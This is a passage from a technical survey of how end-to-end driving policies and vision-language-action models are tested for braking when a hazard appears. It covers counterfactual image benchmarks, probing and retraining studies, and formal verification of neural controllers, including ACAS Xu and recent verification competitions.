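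Yang and colleagues made their pairs by erasing real pedestrians from the images and filling in the background. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones. Removal avoids artificial-looking pedestrians, but it works only for recorded situations. The car was standing still in most of these scenes, so Yang and colleagues replayed each scene with input speeds of 4 and 8 m/s as well as the recorded speed. Of the 4,428 combinations of policy, scene and speed, 787 required a reaction, and 15 of those showed genuine avoidance.

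*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of hazards by using an image-editing model to insert them from written instructions. Its 3,181 pairs include 21 types of hazard, such as blocked lanes, damaged road surfaces and conflicts over right of way. The editor positions objects less exactly than 3D rendering does and may alter other parts of the picture. Luo and colleagues inspected 168 edits that had passed an automated review and accepted 163. Their unsafe rate is the share of plans that enter the hazard region. It does not subtract the rate for plans made without the hazard in view, so it measures how dangerous the plans are but not how much the policy's reaction helped.

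### A diagnostic procedure

Together, the methods in these studies allow an evaluator to separate the four failures:

1. Build the pairs, and confirm with an independent detector that the hazard is visible in one input and absent from the other.
2. Keep the pairs in which the plan made without the hazard in view would hit it. Where even full braking comes too late, judge the policy by impact speed.
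3. Measure how far the plan changes when the hazard appears. Compare this with the change caused by an irrelevant edit, such as different lighting, and by a different random seed if the policy samples its plans.
4. If the hazard changes the plan no more than these controls do, train a simple classifier to detect the hazard from the network's internal signals, and test it on other scenes. If it succeeds, the policy perceives the hazard but ignores it. If it fails, the policy has probably not perceived it.
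5. If the plan does change, check whether it passes closer to the hazard or reaches it faster. Either means that the response goes the wrong way.
6. If the response goes the right way but the plan still hits the hazard, record the contact speed and when the braking starts, to find out whether it is too weak or too late.
7. Repeat the test in closed loop.

Step 4 is the least certain. A classifier may find information that the planner never uses, or miss information stored in a form too complex for it. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) tests more directly whether the planner uses a detection, by deleting one detected road user at a time inside the network and rerunning only the planning part. If the plan stays the same, the planner was not using that detection. This test works only for networks with a separate internal entry for each road user, such as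 SparseDrive, which the paper audits.

The number of images needed depends on the question. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 images are enough to show that a lighting change affects a policy more than a pedestrian does. They estimate that it would take 57 to 1,326 images, depending on the policy, to show that seeing a pedestrian improves safety at all, because few recorded scenes require a reaction.

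### How strongly the models react

*ReactBench-AD* tests four VLAs: Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive. It also tests two "world-action models", DriveWAM and SimWAM, which build on a network pretrained to generate video. The table shows the safety gain in percentage points at the longest look-ahead time, 2 s.

| Model and data | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
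| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |

Alpamayo 1.5 had the best single result, for a standing pedestrian in NVIDIA's data, but 62% of its plans there were still unsafe. NAVSIM is a less fair test of the Alpamayo models, because they received input from fewer cameras and at a lower frame rate than in training.

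Most of these collisions were easy to avoid. A car travelling at speed v that would reach a stationary object in τ seconds has a distance of vτ in which to stop, so it must decelerate at v/(2τ). At 40 km/h, the highest speed in the benchmark, this is 2.8 m/s² with 2 s to go, well below full braking. With 0.5 s to go it is 11.1 m/s², which is more than tyres usually allow. *ReactBench-AD* classes 22% of the NAVSIM scenes and 28% of the NVIDIA scenes at 0.5 s as unavoidable, and leaving them out hardly changes the results. That calculation assumes that braking starts at once. With the half-second delay of the running example, no car could brake in time at 0.5 s, so results at the longer look-ahead times are better evidence about the policies.

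The contact speeds show which models responded too weakly and which barely responded. With a standing pedestrian 1 s ahead in NVIDIA's data, only about 5% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were safe, but seeing the pedestrian lowered the mean contact speed from 20.5 to 11.4 km/h. A collision rate would have hidden most of that reaction. Among the four models trained on NAVSIM, seeing the object never lowered the mean contact speed by as much as 2 km/h. When a crossing pedestrian appeared, 35% of AutoVLA's plans changed by less than 5 cm on average.

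### Perceived, but with too little effect

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Alpamayo 1.5 reacts so weakly to hazards. It examines whether the network contains information about the hazard, how much that information influences the plan, and whether the network can produce a safe plan at all.

One test used pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator, with and without a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead. The planned paths ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples. Yet a simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the network's visual signals, with a 0.998 probability of ranking a scene with an obstacle above one without. At 8 m, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late to avoid the obstacle.

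Cercola and colleagues measured each input's influence by removing inputs one at a time in 120 real scenes. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Some of this is reasonable, since any driver's plan depends on current speed. In another 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated at 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. Most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb, which required no braking, so the simulated pairs are stronger evidence. The planner's reliance on the car's own motion over what the cameras show fits causal confusion.

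To find out whether the network could brake safely, they changed how it generates a path, without changing its weights. Alpamayo 1.5 starts from random noise and turns it into a path over several steps. Cercola and colleagues added a correction to each step:

x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt · u(x_k) − η_k · ∇E(x_k).

Here x_k is the unfinished path at step k, Δt is the step size and u is the change the network outputs. E is a penalty that grows as the path extends past a safe stopping point, ∇E is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η_k sets the strength of the correction. The stopping point came from the obstacle's exact position and length, which the simulator supplied.

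With this guidance, the share of paths that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining collisions were at 8 m, which left too little distance to stop. The network can therefore produce braking that it normally doesn't. Choosing the best of several ordinary plans would not have been enough, because in 21.5% of the real scenes all six sampled paths ran into the obstacle.

The failure persisted in closed loop. Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary car 40 m ahead in 24 reconstructed scenes and let the policy replan as it approached. The policy drove 18 of the scenes cleanly without the added car, but 13 of those 18 ended in a front collision when the car was present. Stopping would have required decelerating at no more than 1.4 m/s² when the policy needed to brake. In a stricter test, a car already driving ahead in the recording came to a stop. Of the 24 scenes in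 which avoiding it required braking, 13 ended in contact without guidance and none did with guidance.

Zero collisions in 24 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 12%. The guidance was also always on and was given the car's exact position, and it stopped a median of 18 m short, which is very cautious. In a further experiment, Cercola and colleagues estimated the obstacle's position from the network's signals. At six new sites in CARLA, this cut the share of intruding paths from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% using exact positions. The estimator failed in another simulator. Even after refitting, it had trouble telling a stopped car from a moving one, so it could cause false braking in ordinary traffic.

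### Written reasoning and the action

The Alpamayo models write a sentence of reasoning before they output a path. When *ReactBench-AD* added a pedestrian, this sentence nearly always changed to mention the pedestrian and say to slow down or stop, but most of the paths still did not brake enough. The two models recognised a standing pedestrian in the lane about equally often (60% and 56% of cases), but by the end of the plan Alpamayo 1.5 had slowed by 13.0 km/h and Alpamayo 2 by only 7.7 km/h.

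The models failed differently on inserted cars. Alpamayo 1.5 described them as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 usually wrote that it should keep its distance, as if the car were moving. The models detected the cars but misjudged their motion, which is closer to a failure of perception.

Tests that replace the text show that it has little control over the path. Forcing Alpamayo 1.5 to continue from the words "Come to a full stop immediately" raised the share of plans without a collision by 7 to 15 points, depending on the object, but more than half of the plans still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, no replacement text changed the share by more than 2.6 points. Including the object in the visual input improved safety more than describing it in the text.

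Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four VLAs without changing the images. Any rewording can shift the output slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path at most 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the reasoning text changed the outputs of AutoVLA and ORION more than reversing its meaning did.

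They also compared each model's stated direction with the direction of its path. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, about what a coin toss would give. This measure is rough for small manoeuvres, because a car that moves slightly to the right in a left-hand bend still ends up on the left.

When a hazard is unusual, a policy's reasoning can fail as well as its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues inserted fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was appropriate in 16.9% of cases, its path in 15.4%, and both in 4.6%. For a model they trained to keep its observations, reasoning and actions consistent, both were appropriate in 7.6% of cases, but with so few scenes the difference is about five successes against three. Another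 AI model judged the answers, and Foutter and colleagues describe the results as a directional signal, not a measure of driving competence.

Engineers can use a model's written reasoning to find perception errors, such as mistaking a stationary car for a moving one. But a safety case should rely on the measured path of the vehicle the model controls, because the written reasoning is not evidence that the vehicle will brake.

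### Responses in the wrong direction

A policy can change its plan substantially in response to a pedestrian without making the plan safer. At the recorded speeds, Yang and colleagues found 121 cases in which the pedestrian changed the plan substantially and by more than a change of lighting did. The plan moved farther from the pedestrian in 43 of these cases and closer in 42. SimLingo moved towards the pedestrian more often than away (32 cases against 13). Its developers trained it in a simulator, so unfamiliar real images may explain part of this result.

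*ExceptionDrive* reports similar cases. Of the seven planners tested, Impromptu VLA changed its plans the most, by 2.2 m on average, but 79% of its plans still entered the hazard region. ST-P3 changed its plans by only 1.6 m and had the lowest share entering the region, at 78%. Luo and colleagues show examples of plans that shifted in an unsuitable direction, but do not report how many did.

Irrelevant changes to the images often affected the policies' plans more than the pedestrian did. When Yang and colleagues darkened the images to resemble night, this changed all six policies' plans more than removing the pedestrian did. DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster in the dark and passed closer to the pedestrian. A test that rewarded any large change of plan would count such instability as responsiveness.

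### Objections and controls

The models may fail to react to an inserted object because it looks artificial. An independent detector found the added objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images in *ReactBench-AD*, and the Alpamayo models' reasoning usually mentioned the pedestrians. *ReactBench-AD* also includes a control with 308 unedited images of real stationary vehicles, which changes only the speed data so that the car appears to be heading for a collision. ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM produced no safe plans at look-ahead times of 0.5 and 1.0 s. At 1.5 s, where braking at 3 m/s² or less was enough, at most 1% of their plans were safe. This is good evidence that artificial appearance does not explain these three models' failure to react to vehicles. There is no equivalent control for pedestrians, although Yang and colleagues found equally weak reactions to real ones.

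A stronger objection is that an open-loop test judges a single plan, and the policy might brake in the next one. *ReactBench-AD*, *ExceptionDrive* and the study by Yang and colleagues are all open-loop. Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 still collided in closed loop, where it could replan, but they ran the full diagnosis only on that model and only in simulation. The other models could do better in closed loop than their first plans suggest.

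None of the controls addresses the difference between research models and products. The tests used released research versions, while a production car may run a different network alongside conventional code that can brake independently. In Cercola and colleagues' setup, Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.3 s to compute each plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 32 m, so that configuration is too slow for the road. The failure rates are also not crash rates, because the scenes are deliberately dangerous. Measuring how often deployed vehicles crash requires data from the road. The tests do show that a manufacturer cannot assume a model with a high benchmark score will brake in an emergency. Running the same test on the production system would show whether that product does.

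### How training weakens and restores the reaction

*ReactBench-AD* compares the released versions of ReCogDrive and SimWAM from each stage of training. The table gives each version's safety gain at 2 s for cars travelling below 20 km/h and its score on the ordinary NAVSIM benchmark.

| Version | NAVSIM score | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive, language model trained on driving | 84.1 | +5.0 | +10.4 |
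| ReCogDrive, after imitation learning | 86.5 | +1.4 | +4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, after reinforcement learning | 90.8 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| SimWAM, after imitation learning | 90.3 | +2.1 | +6.1 |
| SimWAM, after reinforcement learning | 91.9 | +1.3 | +4.1 |

Every stage raised the score on ordinary driving and reduced the policy's reaction to hazards. The largest drop, between ReCogDrive's first two versions, is hard to interpret because the part of the network that produces the path also changed. A likely explanation for the overall trend is that the training data contained so few emergencies that optimising for ordinary driving gradually weakened the reaction.

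More reinforcement learning on hazard scenes would probably not have fixed this. The method used for ReCogDrive compares several plans for the same scene and reinforces the better ones, so it needs at least one good plan among them. Of 300 hazard scenes with 32 plans each, only 1.3% had a safe plan that training would have reinforced.

The benchmark's developers therefore wrote the target trajectories for the hazard scenes themselves. They kept each recorded path but changed the speed so that the car braked steadily and stopped 1 m before the object, or braked at 8 m/s² if it could not stop in time. They trained the imitation-learning version of ReCogDrive on 11,742 such scenes and on equal numbers of unedited scenes and scenes with the same objects beside the path. They included the harmless objects so that the model would not learn to brake for anything that looked edited. Training changed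 only the part of the model that produces the path and took 276 steps.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety gain, all objects and look-ahead times | +0.5 | +41.4 |
| Change in contact speed | −0.3 km/h | −9.9 km/h |
| Ordinary NAVSIM score | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Safety gain for animals, absent from training | +0.1 | +28.1 |
| Safe plans with real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |

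Since the visual part of the network stayed the same, it must already have contained much of the information needed to brake. The results for animals and real vehicles show that the model learned to do more than recognise the inserted objects. But almost no plan made without the object in view is safe, so a gain of 41.4 points still leaves more than half of the plans unsafe.

Unnecessary braking rose only slightly. In the original scenes, the retrained model planned to cover at least 20% less distance in 0.9% of cases (about 29 of 3,228), and it never braked harder than 4.5 m/s². That share is small for a benchmark, but such plans could be frequent on the road, where a car makes several plans a second.

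The target paths also assume that the brakes act at once. In the running example, the method would set a target deceleration of 6.9 m/s², just enough to stop 1 m before the pedestrian. If the brakes acted half a second late, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 33 km/h, compared with 29 km/h under full braking with the same delay. A team using the method should include its own car's delay when it calculates the targets.

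Two other studies used training similar to that in *ReactBench-AD* but, unlike it, tested the retrained models in closed loop. *CriticalScenes* (2026) turned ordinary recordings into hazard scenes with matching escape paths, and training on them reduced SparseDrive's collision rate in the NeuroNCAP simulator from 52.7% to 28.2%. The improvement varied between planners, and better open-loop predictions did not always bring an equal gain in safety. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) searched for scenes in which a particular planner fails. Training each planner on 50 of its own scenes reduced SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. When DiffusionDrive trained on SparseDrive's scenes instead, its rate fell by 6.7 points rather than 18.3, so developers may have to generate new scenes for each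 planner.

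## Proving properties of the network and of the control loop

Tests show how a policy behaves only on the inputs tried, while a proof can cover every input in a region. Several programs now search for such proofs automatically. They can check a single output of a fairly large network, or the whole control loop over several seconds if the network is small.

### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network, a region P of inputs and a forbidden set Q of outputs. The verifier checks whether any input in P gives an output in Q. For a network that turns distance and speed into a braking command, P might contain every combination of a distance from 14 to 16 m and a speed from 13 to 14 m/s, and Q every command below 7 m/s².

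A "yes" answer comes with a counterexample, an input in P that anyone can check by running the network on it. "No" means that the property holds for all of P. "Timed out" means that the tool ran out of time before finding an answer, so it is not evidence either way. The labels in tool reports are easy to misread because they describe the search for a counterexample. "Sat" means that one exists, and "unsat" means that the property holds.

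### A proof by hand

An invented network with two ReLU units is enough to show the method. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With gap d in metres, speed v in m/s and commanded deceleration b in m/s², the network is

h₁ = max(0, v − d/2 + 4)

h₂ = max(0, v − d/2 − 4)

b = h₁ − h₂.

The command rises from 0 to 8 as the gap shrinks or the speed grows, then stays at 8. At 50 km/h, the network commands full braking at any gap below 19.8 m.

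The simplest way to bound the output is to work out the lowest and highest value of each unit in turn. In P, v − d/2 lies between 13 − 8 = 5 and 14 − 7 = 7. So h₁ lies between 9 and 11, h₂ lies between 1 and 3, and b lies between 9 − 3 = 6 and 11 − 1 = 10. The property requires at least 7, so these interval bounds do not prove it. They do not disprove it either, because no input gives a command of 6. To get 6, h₁ would have to take its value for the slowest car at the largest gap while h₂ took its value for the fastest car at the smallest gap.

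Splitting P into smaller regions reduces this error:

| Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | h₁ | h₂ | Lower bound on b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13–13.5 | 14–15 | 9.5–10.5 | 1.5–2.5 | 7 |
| 13–13.5 | 15–16 | 9–10 | 1–2 | 7 |
| 13.5–14 | 14–15 | 10–11 | 2–3 | 7 |
| 13.5–14 | 15–16 | 9.5–10.5 | 1.5–2.5 | 7 |

The four pieces cover all of P, so the network always commands at least 7 m/s² there.

Halving the range of every input produces 4 pieces for two inputs and 32 for five, but far too many for an image with thousands of pixels. Better tools need fewer splits because they carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. In this example both units are positive throughout P, so b = (v − d/2 + 4) − (v − d/2 − 4) = 8, and no split is needed. If a unit's input could have either sign, the tool can enclose the unit's output between two straight lines, or split the query into two cases, one with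 the unit active and one with its output at zero.

A counterexample sometimes reveals a fault in the property rather than in the network. If P included gaps up to 24 m, a tool would find that the network commands only 5 m/s² at a speed of 13 m/s and a gap of 24 m. But after a half-second delay the car would still have 17.5 m left, and braking at 4.8 m/s² would stop it within that distance. The property would therefore require harder braking than necessary.

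### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its design used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks, under 3 MB in total, as a possible replacement for the table. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

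Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a wrong output between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead searched for proofs that no such output exists. It showed that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In a network with 300 units, treating each as either active or zero could mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units.

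Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables, temporarily lets them violate the ReLU function, and corrects the violations one by one. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. Often, only about 10% of the units had to be split.

| Property | Networks | Result |
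| --- | --- | --- |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
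| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Proved |

The 41 proofs of the top property took 110 hours in total. The 35 violations were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The violation after "weak left" was a real fault. It confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had shown, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

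These networks are now a routine benchmark. In the 2026 competition for verification tools, the ten properties made up 186 queries, each with a time limit of 116 s. Three tools answered all 186, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, and found that 139 hold and 47 are violated. The fastest tool needed about two seconds or less for many queries. Better hardware accounts for part of the improvement over Reluplex.

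### What current tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers, none marked wrong, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

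The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier, for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Each property covers small changes to the pixels of a single photograph, so the proofs do not apply to other photographs.

A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition included three traffic-sign classifiers with fewer than 2 million parameters each. No tool proved any of their 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Transformers, which are at the core of most VLAs, are even harder to verify. The networks in one transformer benchmark had to be shrunk to at most 76,000 parameters, while even the reduced in-car model that NVIDIA described has about 2 billion.

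The verification tools make mistakes. Eight of the 13 had at least one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT had 94. Since nobody knows the right answer to most queries, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but α,β-CROWN reported proofs for only 123. ACT received full marks, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, so the result is weak evidence that its proofs are sound.

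Rounding also casts doubt on the proofs, which usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. In a new set of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported that 34 properties held and 16 were violated, but PyRAT reported 17 violations. At least one query therefore received both a proof and a counterexample, yet neither tool lost points. This is probably because a rule accepts counterexamples whose outputs miss the forbidden set by at most 0.0001, but doesn't count them as refuting another tool's proof.

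For a safety case, a developer should confirm important proofs with a second, independently written tool and leave a margin for rounding errors, for example by proving 7.01 m/s² where the requirement is 7. A better long-term solution, which Ladner and colleagues name, is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Correct outputs and safe trajectories

A network can give the right output at every moment covered by a proof and still be part of an unsafe system. The small braking network commands at least 7 m/s² throughout P, but a car doing 50 km/h with a pedestrian 15 m ahead will still hit the pedestrian. Avoiding the collision depends on what the network commanded earlier, when the gap was larger. The ACAS Xu proofs likewise show that a network never gives certain bad advice in certain situations, but not that an aircraft following its advice stays clear of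 others. Katz and colleagues leave that question to future work.

Proving it requires a closed-loop analysis, which includes the machine's motion as well as the network. The tool starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of gaps and speeds, and repeats three steps:

1. Bound the commands that the network can give for any state in the set.
2. Use the equations of motion to bound the states that those commands can lead to by the next control update.
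3. Check the new set against the unsafe states, then use it as the starting set for the next round.

The exact reachable set is usually too complicated to compute, so the tool computes a simpler set that contains it, called an over-approximation. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for the period analysed. If it does contain unsafe states, they may be there only because of approximation error, so the tool reports "unknown" unless it finds an actual trajectory that violates the property.

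### How the error grows

The braking network also shows how quickly this error can build up. Suppose the gap is 30 to 31 m and the speed is 13 to 14 m/s. The network updates its command every 0.1 s, and the brakes respond at once. In each step the gap falls by 0.1v and the speed by 0.1b.

At the start, b lies between 1.5 and 3 m/s². With interval bounds, the speed after one step lies between 13 − 0.3 = 12.7 and 14 − 0.15 = 13.85 m/s. The true range is narrower, from 12.8 to 13.75 m/s, because the network brakes faster cars harder. Interval bounds lose that connection and allow the slowest car to brake hardest. The error carries over into every later step:

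| Time | True width of the speed range | Width from interval bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.95 m/s | 1.15 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m/s | 1.98 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 0.53 m/s | 3.82 m/s |

The controller brings the cars' speeds closer together, but after one second the computed range is seven times too wide. Practical tools reduce the error by using sets that record how quantities depend on each other, for example that a higher speed goes with harder braking. They also split the starting set into pieces and analyse each one separately, which takes more computation.

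### A verified braking benchmark

A yearly competition for closed-loop verification tools includes a learned cruise controller that has to respond when the car ahead slows down. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe its network as five layers of 20 neurons. The inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two cars. The output is an acceleration command, updated every 0.1 s.

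The car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s (about 108 km/h), 79 to 100 m behind a car travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The lead car then brakes at about 2 m/s². For the next 5 s, the distance must stay above

10 m + 1.4 s × own speed,

which is about 52 m at the starting speed. All four tools in the competition proved this, in times ranging from 0.12 to 3.2 s. The proof covers every combination of starting values in those ranges, which no number of simulations could do.

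However, the scenario is much easier than an emergency stop. Under the benchmark's equations, a car that ignored the lead car and stayed at 30.2 m/s would still be about 67 m behind it after 5 s, and would not come too close until more than 6 s had passed. The proof therefore rules out a controller that speeds up substantially, but not one that fails to brake. A useful check on any such result is to run the same analysis with a controller that does nothing, because the result is evidence of braking only if that controller fails.

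### Results on other closed-loop problems

The competition's 12 problems also include VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot whether to climb or descend. It uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. In the test, the pilot's aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The advice leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration, so the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach each analysed a middle choice and the worst one.

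| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 ft/s, whether the property holds depends on how the pilot carries out the advice. Queries about the networks alone could not reveal this dependence. At the two highest rates, no controller could meet the requirement if the other aircraft starts 129 feet below, as with the pedestrian at 15 m. Even the strongest upward acceleration that any advice allows, a third of gravity, leaves less than 100 feet of separation after two seconds.

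In other problems, the difficulty lies in the analysis. Simulations of a spacecraft docking manoeuvre look safe, but the reachable set that CORA computes "explodes over time", and no tool has solved the full problem. JuliaReach proved the manoeuvre safe only after the range of starting velocities was halved. To prove that a small drone reaches and holds its target height, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. Controllers that update very often are also hard to verify, because each update adds error.

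How a network is trained can make it easier to verify. One problem has two versions of a network that steers a robot around an obstacle, one trained in the ordinary way on single points and the other on whole sets of nearby states. CORA verified the ordinary version in 412 s and the set-trained version in 2.3 s. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained version.

Progress from year to year has been slow. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) evaluated five tools on the same 12 problems. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same cases, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues call them "fairly simple" and want larger networks and richer dynamics in future editions.

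### What the proofs assume

A closed-loop proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and small changes to the model can reverse the result. In a pendulum-balancing problem, three tools proved the property using a model in which the network updates its command every 0.05 s. The fourth, immrax, used a model with continuous updates and found a violation. For a car, a proof that assumes braking at 8 m/s² does not apply on a wet road where the tyres allow only 5 m/s². Engineers can enter a range of decelerations, but the reachable set then grows faster and the proof becomes harder to find.

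The proofs also assume that the network receives the true state, or an estimate with a known error. If a pedestrian is 15 m ahead but the sensors report 30 m, the small braking network commands only 2.9 m/s² at 50 km/h. The proof about P is still correct, but it does not apply because the reported gap lies outside P. With camera input, each state can correspond to a vast number of images, and Mitra and colleagues find that most realistic, state-of-the-art networks are too large to verify formally. Closed-loop proofs are therefore most useful for small controllers that receive a few measured quantities, or for a small module placed beside a larger policy.

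A proof covers one fixed set of weights, so the developer must repeat it after retraining the network or rounding its weights to fit the car's processor. For a network the size of those in ACAS Xu, repeating the proof takes minutes and can be part of every software release. The developer should treat a "timed out" result as a failure to prove the property, even if an earlier version of the network passed.

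## Proving safety when the input is a camera image

A closed-loop proof starts from a range of true states and bounds the commands the network can give in those states. With a camera-based policy, this fails at the first step because the network receives an image, and no formula gives the set of images that a true state can produce.

### What such a formula would need to cover

Geometry determines part of the relation between a pedestrian's distance and the camera image. An ideal camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows a 1.7 m tall pedestrian as 1,000 × 1.7/15 = 113 pixels high at 15 m, and 106 pixels high at 16 m. But the pixels also change with the colour of the pedestrian's coat (black or yellow), the weather (sun or drizzle) and the background (a hedge or a lorry), even when the distance stays at 15 m.

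Verification tools can handle a set such as "this photograph, with every pixel changed by up to 1%", but this is the wrong set for a camera that moves. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that turning the camera slightly could change every pixel in the image. Raising the 1% limit enough to include the turned view would also include so many meaningless images that nothing could be proved.

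Researchers have therefore replaced the real camera, or the camera and perception network together, with a mathematical model. How well the resulting proofs apply to the real system depends on how accurately the model represents what it replaces.

### A geometric camera model

Automated landing suits the geometric approach because a runway can be drawn as two straight lines. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) model an ideal camera that takes images of 16 × 16 pixels, where a pixel is on if an edge of the runway crosses it and off otherwise. They rewrite this camera as a ReLU network, with weights calculated by hand, and connect it to the trained controller. The combined network maps the aircraft's position to its command, and an ordinary verification tool can analyze it.

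A camera's projection divides by distance, which a ReLU network cannot compute exactly because it can only represent piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image, instead of in metres. These coordinates already include the division, so whether the edge crosses the border of a pixel depends only on the signs of a few linear expressions, which ReLU units can compute. The network that models the camera needs 68 units per pixel for each runway edge, or 17,408 for the whole image, while the controller has two layers of 128 units.

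Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible states into 4,096 regions. From the aircraft's equations of motion, they worked out how far the command could vary within each region without the aircraft reaching an unsafe state in the next 20 steps of 0.1 s. A verifier then checked that the joined network stayed within that limit. They report that the controller is safe and that each region took an average of 76 s. All 4,096 regions would take about 86 hours at that rate, but the published timings cover only 100 random regions and the first 500.

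The guarantee covers every image the model camera can produce. It applies to a real aircraft only if the real camera produces the same images, with no noise and nothing in view except the runway edges. The aircraft must also fly straight towards the runway at constant speed, without wind.

Estornell and colleagues extend the idea to scenes with several moving parts. One of their test cases is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. The proof goes through these steps:

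1. Cut the image into parts, here the two links, and record how each part moves with the state. The first link rotates. The second rotates too, and the end of the first carries it along.
2. For a range of joint angles, calculate a lower and an upper bound on every pixel of each part.
3. Layer the parts over the background to get bounds on the whole image.
4. Pass these bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to bound the next state, and repeat.

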